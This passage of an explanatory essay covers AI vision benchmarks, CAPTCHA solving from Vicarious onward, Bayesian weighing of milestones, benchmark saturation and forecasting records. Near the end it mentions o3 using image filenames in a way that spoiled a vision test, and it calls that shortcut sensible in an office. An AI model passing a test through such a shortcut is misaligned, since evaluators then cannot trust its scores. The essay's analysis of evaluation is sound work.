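| Recognized it, but wrong even with the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Recognized it, and right only with the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Right the first time | up to 35% | up to 21% |

In one example, a model placed a pale tussock moth, a species that lives in Europe and Asia, on the East Coast of North America. The model answered yes when asked whether the picture showed one. A person who recognized the moth but didn't know where it lived would have made the same kind of mistake, which isn't a failure of eyesight. The middle rows of the table suggest that most of the models' errors were like this or came from failing to connect the picture with a fact they had learned.

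The recognition check was rather easy, because accepting a name is easier than producing one. A model that could tell only that the picture showed some kind of moth could pass if the wrong names belonged to very different insects. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't establish the cause of each error. The success rates are low partly because Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the four models could answer when given a blank picture.

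Models can also detect the relevant details in a picture and fail to use them. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars of different colors. The rule was that a model should either list the possibilities or ask which car the user meant. The models gave a single answer at least 95% of the time. When they had to list the cars before answering, four models still gave a single answer 49% to 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 10% of the time. When the pictures were marked and the models were told to inspect them, judge whether there was only one candidate and then decide, all five followed the rule in 87% to 91% of cases.

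Dai and colleagues write in their summary that models that had correctly listed the candidates still gave a single answer more than 95% of the time, but that figure comes from tests that didn't ask for a list. The figures from tests that did ask are lower, but still high enough to show that seeing several cars often didn't affect the answer. It is less clear whether this is a mistake, because the researchers graded the models against a rule, not against what people do. A person might also name the color of the biggest car. The successful instructions also told the models how to handle several candidates, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the researchers wanted.

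In another of the team's tests, models had to identify what stage a physical change had reached, for example whether a tool had touched an object yet. They averaged 27% and gained 53 points when the researchers told them which two stages to distinguish and what to look for. More than half of that gain appeared when the researchers only narrowed the choice to two stages, which would also help a model that was guessing, so the improvement may not mean that the models had detected the evidence all along.

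These studies limit what a comparison of errors can show, because κ counts every wrong answer the same way. If a model misses questions about moths because it lacks facts, and people miss them because the pictures are blurred, κ will be low even if both see the moths equally well. Silhouettes are a cleaner test, because an observer who recognizes the outline only needs to choose a name from a short list.

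### How much unlike mistakes matter

Geirhos and colleagues argue that when machines and people make different mistakes, this is evidence that they use different strategies, regardless of their scores. The evidence mostly supports their claim about similarity in errors and process. By 2026, a few models made the same mistakes as people on silhouettes, but when the task was to pick the odd object out, even the most humanlike model's choices hardly matched people's.

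Someone who only needs the work done can reply that this matters little. A company that wants captions for its photographs cares whether they are accurate, not which part of the picture the model relied on, and a website's owner cares only whether bots get in. Both are concerned with score parity, and Murlidaran and Eckstein's results support them on captions. Different mistakes can even be useful. If a person and a machine each read 90% of a set of labels correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the labels will be misread by both, so comparing their answers would expose nearly every mistake. If they made the same mistakes, the comparison would expose none.

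This reply works as long as the pictures stay the same. A solver's reliance on texture may do no harm until drawings replace the photographs, so mistakes unlike people's can be an early sign that a system may transfer poorly to new material. The reply also fails when a model is meant to predict how people will respond. Athreya and Malladi studied models because designers have begun to use them in place of human viewers to check whether a chart is easy to read. A model that reads the chart better than people do, or makes different mistakes, would be a poor guide to what will confuse readers.

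CAPTCHA designers can also use the differences between human and machine mistakes. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the person and the program had the same total score, 900 right, so the score couldn't be used to distinguish them. But they shared only 20 of their mistakes, so the person recognized 80 pictures that the program didn't. If designers can work out what those 80 have in common and write software that produces more like them, they have a new CAPTCHA, which will work until somebody trains a program on it.

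## What such milestones are worth in a forecast

In October 2013, Vicarious announced that its software had passed its "First Turing Test", by which it meant the text CAPTCHA. The software was an early version of the solver the company later published in *Science*. Vicarious (2013) claimed success rates of up to 90% on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo and PayPal, and said that solving them generally had required understanding how the brain does it. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who sat on Vicarious's board, described the company as "at the forefront of building the first truly intelligent machines".

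Anyone who read about this CAPTCHA defeat had to judge how much closer general AI had come. Forecasters face the same question whenever a machine passes a visual test, and in this case enough time has passed to check those judgments against later progress.

### What Vicarious expected, and what happened

In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, Dileep George, a founder of the company, argued that an algorithm able to solve vision in general would be a general AI, and that CAPTCHA was "a stepping stone to that". The article also reported that the company didn't expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

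The same article reported doubts. Luis von Ahn, co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had received as many as 50 claims of this kind in ten years and couldn't tell how much better this one was. Nils Nilsson, who had taught George at Stanford, thought it was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. Vicarious had released a video but no paper, and Yann LeCun pointed out that other researchers published their results on shared benchmarks.

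*Science* reporter John Bohannan ran a small test of his own. Gizmodo's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI* quotes his account of sending the company some CAPTCHAs from the internet during a video call. The software solved one from PayPal immediately but failed on two others, one with Cyrillic letters and one with a chessboard pattern. The company's other founder, Scott Phoenix, said they hadn't trained it on other languages. That is a fair excuse, since a person who has never learned Cyrillic would struggle too. The chessboard failure is more informative, because a pattern behind familiar letters shouldn't stop most people from reading them. Phoenix also named a harder future test, preparing a meal in an arbitrary kitchen.

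Vicarious went on to raise $250 million and became a supplier of industrial robots, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, bought the business, and a smaller team went with George to the AI laboratory DeepMind. Intrinsic has since moved into Google itself, where it will use Gemini, according to Engadget's *AI robotics company started by Alphabet is joining Google proper*. Gemini was built with the approach Vicarious had hoped to replace, which requires large amounts of training data.

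The solver also lost its lead on CAPTCHAs. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018) beat it by more than 20 percentage points on the reCAPTCHA images from Vicarious' paper and reported the first human-level score on them. Their network guesses at each narrow strip of the image and merges the guesses into a word, so it doesn't need a separate classifier for each letter position. They also stretched and bent the training images at random. Such a network should depend much less on exact spacing, the weakness that Vicarious had exposed in conventional solvers.

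The brain-inspired approach could still succeed, and the date of 2028 hasn't passed. In February 2026, George left DeepMind to lead similar work at Astera, which has committed over $1 billion to it over ten years. McCaleb (2026) argues in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that researchers have underexplored the approach because nearly all of them are scaling up transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. But so far the solver has not become the foundation of general AI, and the most general systems of 2026 came from other work.

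### How far one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out what the announcement was worth. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has broad humanlike vision, and E the event that it passes some test. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain system has broad humanlike vision. The system then passes a well-known CAPTCHA. It would do so with a probability of 95% if it had such vision. But it might well do so anyway, because developers can train a program on that CAPTCHA, so say 60% if it didn't. The forecaster's new probability is

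0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.635, or about 15%.

Now suppose that the system instead passes a family of puzzles unlike anything in its training. With broad vision it would do this 90% of the time, and without it only 5% of the time. The result is

0.90 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.090 / 0.135, or about 67%.

The system passed one test in both cases, and a system with broad vision was slightly less likely to pass the second. Nearly all the difference comes from how likely a system without broad vision was to pass, which is also the hardest probability to estimate. If the "unseen" puzzles resemble some the developer used in training, that probability might be 30% instead of 5%, and the answer would fall from 67% to 25%.

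If the developer trained the system on all five known CAPTCHAs, that training explains every success, and the later ones add little evidence. Treating the five as independent would move the forecaster too far, from 10% to about 52%.

Vicarious' forecast also depended on a second step, from general vision to general intelligence. Even a forecaster who was 67% sure of general vision would have to multiply that 67% by the chance that general intelligence would follow.

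### What to ask about a milestone

Most of the useful questions about a milestone help estimate how likely a system is to pass without the ability the milestone is meant to show. The obvious one is who built the solver and for what purpose. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes ReCAP, a model that solved 84.2% of a set of CAPTCHAs, up from 39.3% before its special training. GPT-5.4, a general agent, solved 56.8%. The highest score comes from the system built for the test, so it is the weakest evidence of general ability. GPT-5.4's score is more informative for a forecaster interested in breadth.

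It also matters whether the challenges were new, and keeping them secret doesn't guarantee that. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that those with private questions had stopped separating the best models about as often as the public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence, but the result makes sense if developers practise on similar questions.

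Interpreting a program's CAPTCHA score requires knowing how well people do. Under the definition in Vicarious' press release, a program breaks a CAPTCHA if it solves as few as 1% of the challenges, and the company's own 90% score came from fitting its solver to one CAPTCHA style.

Reliability matters more for some forecasts than for others. A spammer can keep trying, but a company automating its paperwork needs nearly every attempt to work. Cost matters too. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $342 per game, so it showed that the feat was possible well before it was cheap. The amount of training data a system needs is also relevant, but reports of it can be unreliable. Science Friday put Vicarious' reduction in training images at about 5,000-fold, while ITPro put it at 50,000-fold.

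### How long tests last

A forecaster might also look at how long machines took to do well on earlier tests. The dates below run from when a test was introduced to the first result near the human score or the maximum.

| Test | Introduced | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA's distorted text | 2007 | 99.8%, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013 | About 6 years |
| reCAPTCHA's picture grids | 2014 | 85% for a bot, against 81% for people, in Searles and colleagues, 2023 | 9 years at most |
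| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 months, or not yet |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 80–82%, against 94% for adults, *ResVision*, November 2026 | Not yet |

The table's five rows are too few and too different to establish a trend, although tests do seem to be getting defeated faster. The CAPTCHA service kept making its text harder between 2007 and 2013, when Google's network read it. Researchers and companies also spent far more on ARC-AGI than anyone spent on reading CAPTCHAs. And the table mixes specialised solvers with general models. Specialised programs had defeated the picture grids by 2023, but in 2025 three leading general models still failed most of them.

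Akhtar and colleagues offer a more careful way to say when a test has worn out. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score that anyone seems able to reach. To measure the closeness, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divide the gap by its standard error SE, and calculate

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

The saturation score S is near 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with the noise. The noise estimate is cautious because it treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85%, S is 0.79 on a test with 400 questions, which counts as high saturation, but only 0.32 on one with 10,000, because a larger test can distinguish models whose scores are closer together.

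By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was only somewhat higher among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%). That difference could be due to chance, although age did matter in a fuller analysis that accounted for other properties. A rule such as "tests of this kind last about three years" would therefore be unreliable. The study covers only text benchmarks, and visual ones may behave differently.

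### Mistaking a failure for a limit

The opposite mistake is to treat a task machines can't do now as one they won't be able to do later. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that adding data and computing power no longer brought large gains. Its evidence included the failure of Grok 3, then a new model, to label the basic parts of a bicycle. Like a report of one striking success, this example gives no number of attempts, and it describes one model on one date.

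A failure can be strong evidence about the system that failed. With the illustrative figures for unseen puzzles, a failure lowers the forecaster's probability that the system has broad vision from 10% to about 1%. But that assumes a system with broad vision would fail only a tenth of the time. If clumsy clicking or a poor harness would make it fail half the time, the probability falls only to about 5.5%. Neither figure applies to the system's successor, which may have different training and better tools.

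A failure shared by every leading model may not last. Five models that all score between 0% and 0.5% are as hard to tell apart as five that score 99%, so S is high for them too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a change in how developers build models can end it. The best models were stagnating on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and the stagnation ended within six months.

LeCun claimed more broadly, in an April talk, that systems built on language were "completely helpless" in the physical world and that almost none of them could predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, 2026). Astra's success at predicting moves in ARC-AGI-3 counts against part of this, but those games have exact rules, so we can't infer from them whether a similar system could predict what happens when a robot pulls a plate from the bottom of a stack.

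Some failures last. General models did badly at counting in 2024 and were still clearly worse than people in 2026, although developers knew about the problem and could easily make training pictures. A weakness that survives several generations of models, even with better harnesses and help, is better evidence of a lasting difficulty than one found last week, but it doesn't show when models will overcome it.

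### What past forecasts got right

In 2013, von Ahn told The Independent that if programs learned to read the letters, CAPTCHAs would use something else, such as pictures against a distorting background. Google announced its picture challenges the following year. Von Ahn also predicted that only humans would be able to identify the pictures, but programs later learned to do it too.

Few recorded forecasts concern vision alone, so we have to judge forecasters mostly on other milestones. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage various narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the answers and counted ten milestones that had happened by then, compared with the nine the experts had expected.

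Levermore also calculated a Brier score for their median forecasts, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and the experts scored 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. He then tested for bias by shifting the forecasts. If the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, 0.29. Both scores are worse, so the experts had no large bias in either direction. But these results depend on his judgment of which milestones had happened, and he changed his mind about two of them after publication.

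Experts' forecasts can also change a lot in a short time. In a 2016 survey, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey the date was 2034, 25 years earlier. Respondents had also become more optimistic about a task closer to vision, assembling any LEGO set. A date from such a survey is therefore a rather unstable guide, though these changes don't show which group was right.

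Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and most expecting very fast progress:

| Benchmark | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
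| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OSWorld comes closest to a visual test, because an agent has to navigate a computer screen. The forecasters expected a big improvement, but their forecast was still about 13 points too low. When Epoch first published the comparison, it listed the actual score as 66.3%, and a single later correction raised that score enough to double the forecasters' error. They were also too low on Cybench but too high on SWE-bench, so the table doesn't show a consistent bias.

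The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger record in 2025 with LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, whose predictions it will follow for three years. The project has already shown how easily a forecast can be misread. The institute asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later describe the pace of AI progress, but at first presented their answers as probabilities of each outcome. Expecting 20% of the panel to call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 20% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

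### Moravec's paradox and uneven abilities

Even if past dates are a poor guide, we might still predict the order in which machines will acquire abilities. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult, but couldn't see and move like a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they are highly developed and feel easy, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. On this view, perception should be among the last abilities that machines master.

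Some of the evidence from 2026 fits the paradox, since Astra beat people at mathematics problems with diagrams but not at counting. But reading is perception, and machines read distorted letters better than people in 2005, long before they could write a decent essay. The paradox also treats vision as one ability, so it doesn't explain why reading should come 20 years before following a line. Differences in the available training data may explain more. Labelled examples of text are easy to generate, and the web is full of text, while there is much less data about what a hand feels when it picks up a cup.

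Moravec's paradox may also partly reflect what people notice. We remember the tasks that babies manage and computers don't because they are surprising, and we pay less attention to tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. To test the idea properly, someone would have to choose tasks without knowing how machines do on them, rate how easy each one is for people, and check whether machines took longer to master the easier ones.

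Many researchers now call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made no reading errors but failed tile puzzles. This unevenness is a good reason not to infer one ability from another, but it is little help in forecasting because it doesn't show which tasks models will master next.

Epoch AI notes that models' scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are quite closely correlated with their scores on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks, perhaps because one general factor underlies them all. This correlation is compatible with the jagged profile. Suppose the first model scores 80% at reading and 10% at tracing, and each new model gains ten points at both. The two scores will be perfectly correlated, but reading will reach the human level years before tracing does. So a model's results on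 other tests can help predict whether it will beat its predecessor at a visual task, but they are a poor guide to whether it will match people.

### From seeing to useful work

Most people who forecast AI care less about puzzles than about what work machines will be able to do. A perception score can overstate or understate that ability, because work usually takes many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as finding the right button or reading a figure from a form, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99%, it will finish 82% of the time. A four-point gain on a test of single steps might look like a benchmark leveling off, but it would more than double the number of jobs the agent finishes. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better in both cases.

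OSWorld's tasks take several steps, so its scores are closer to real work than a CAPTCHA's are. But the tasks are simple jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document, with a clear goal and a result that a program can check. Epoch AI says tests of AI research have a similar problem, because they are much tidier than real projects. Its forecasters were better at predicting benchmark scores than their consequences. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Benchmark scores may improve faster than usefulness, as skeptics often say, but this forecast was too low. The revenue figure also doesn't show how much of the work involved vision.

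A machine with the right tools may not need humanlike vision. A program can take a sales figure directly from the file that a person would read on a screen. o3's use of image filenames spoiled a test of vision, but it would be sensible in an office. If the information for a job already exists as text or data, a forecaster who waits for machines to count and trace as people do could be late to predict that machines can do the job.

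Physical work offers fewer shortcuts, but there are some. A warehouse can put a barcode on every box, and a factory can fix the lighting and the position of each part, so that a robot has little left to recognize. Those changes cost money and work only where the owner controls the surroundings. They wouldn't help much with Phoenix's old test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, where the robot would have to find the pans.
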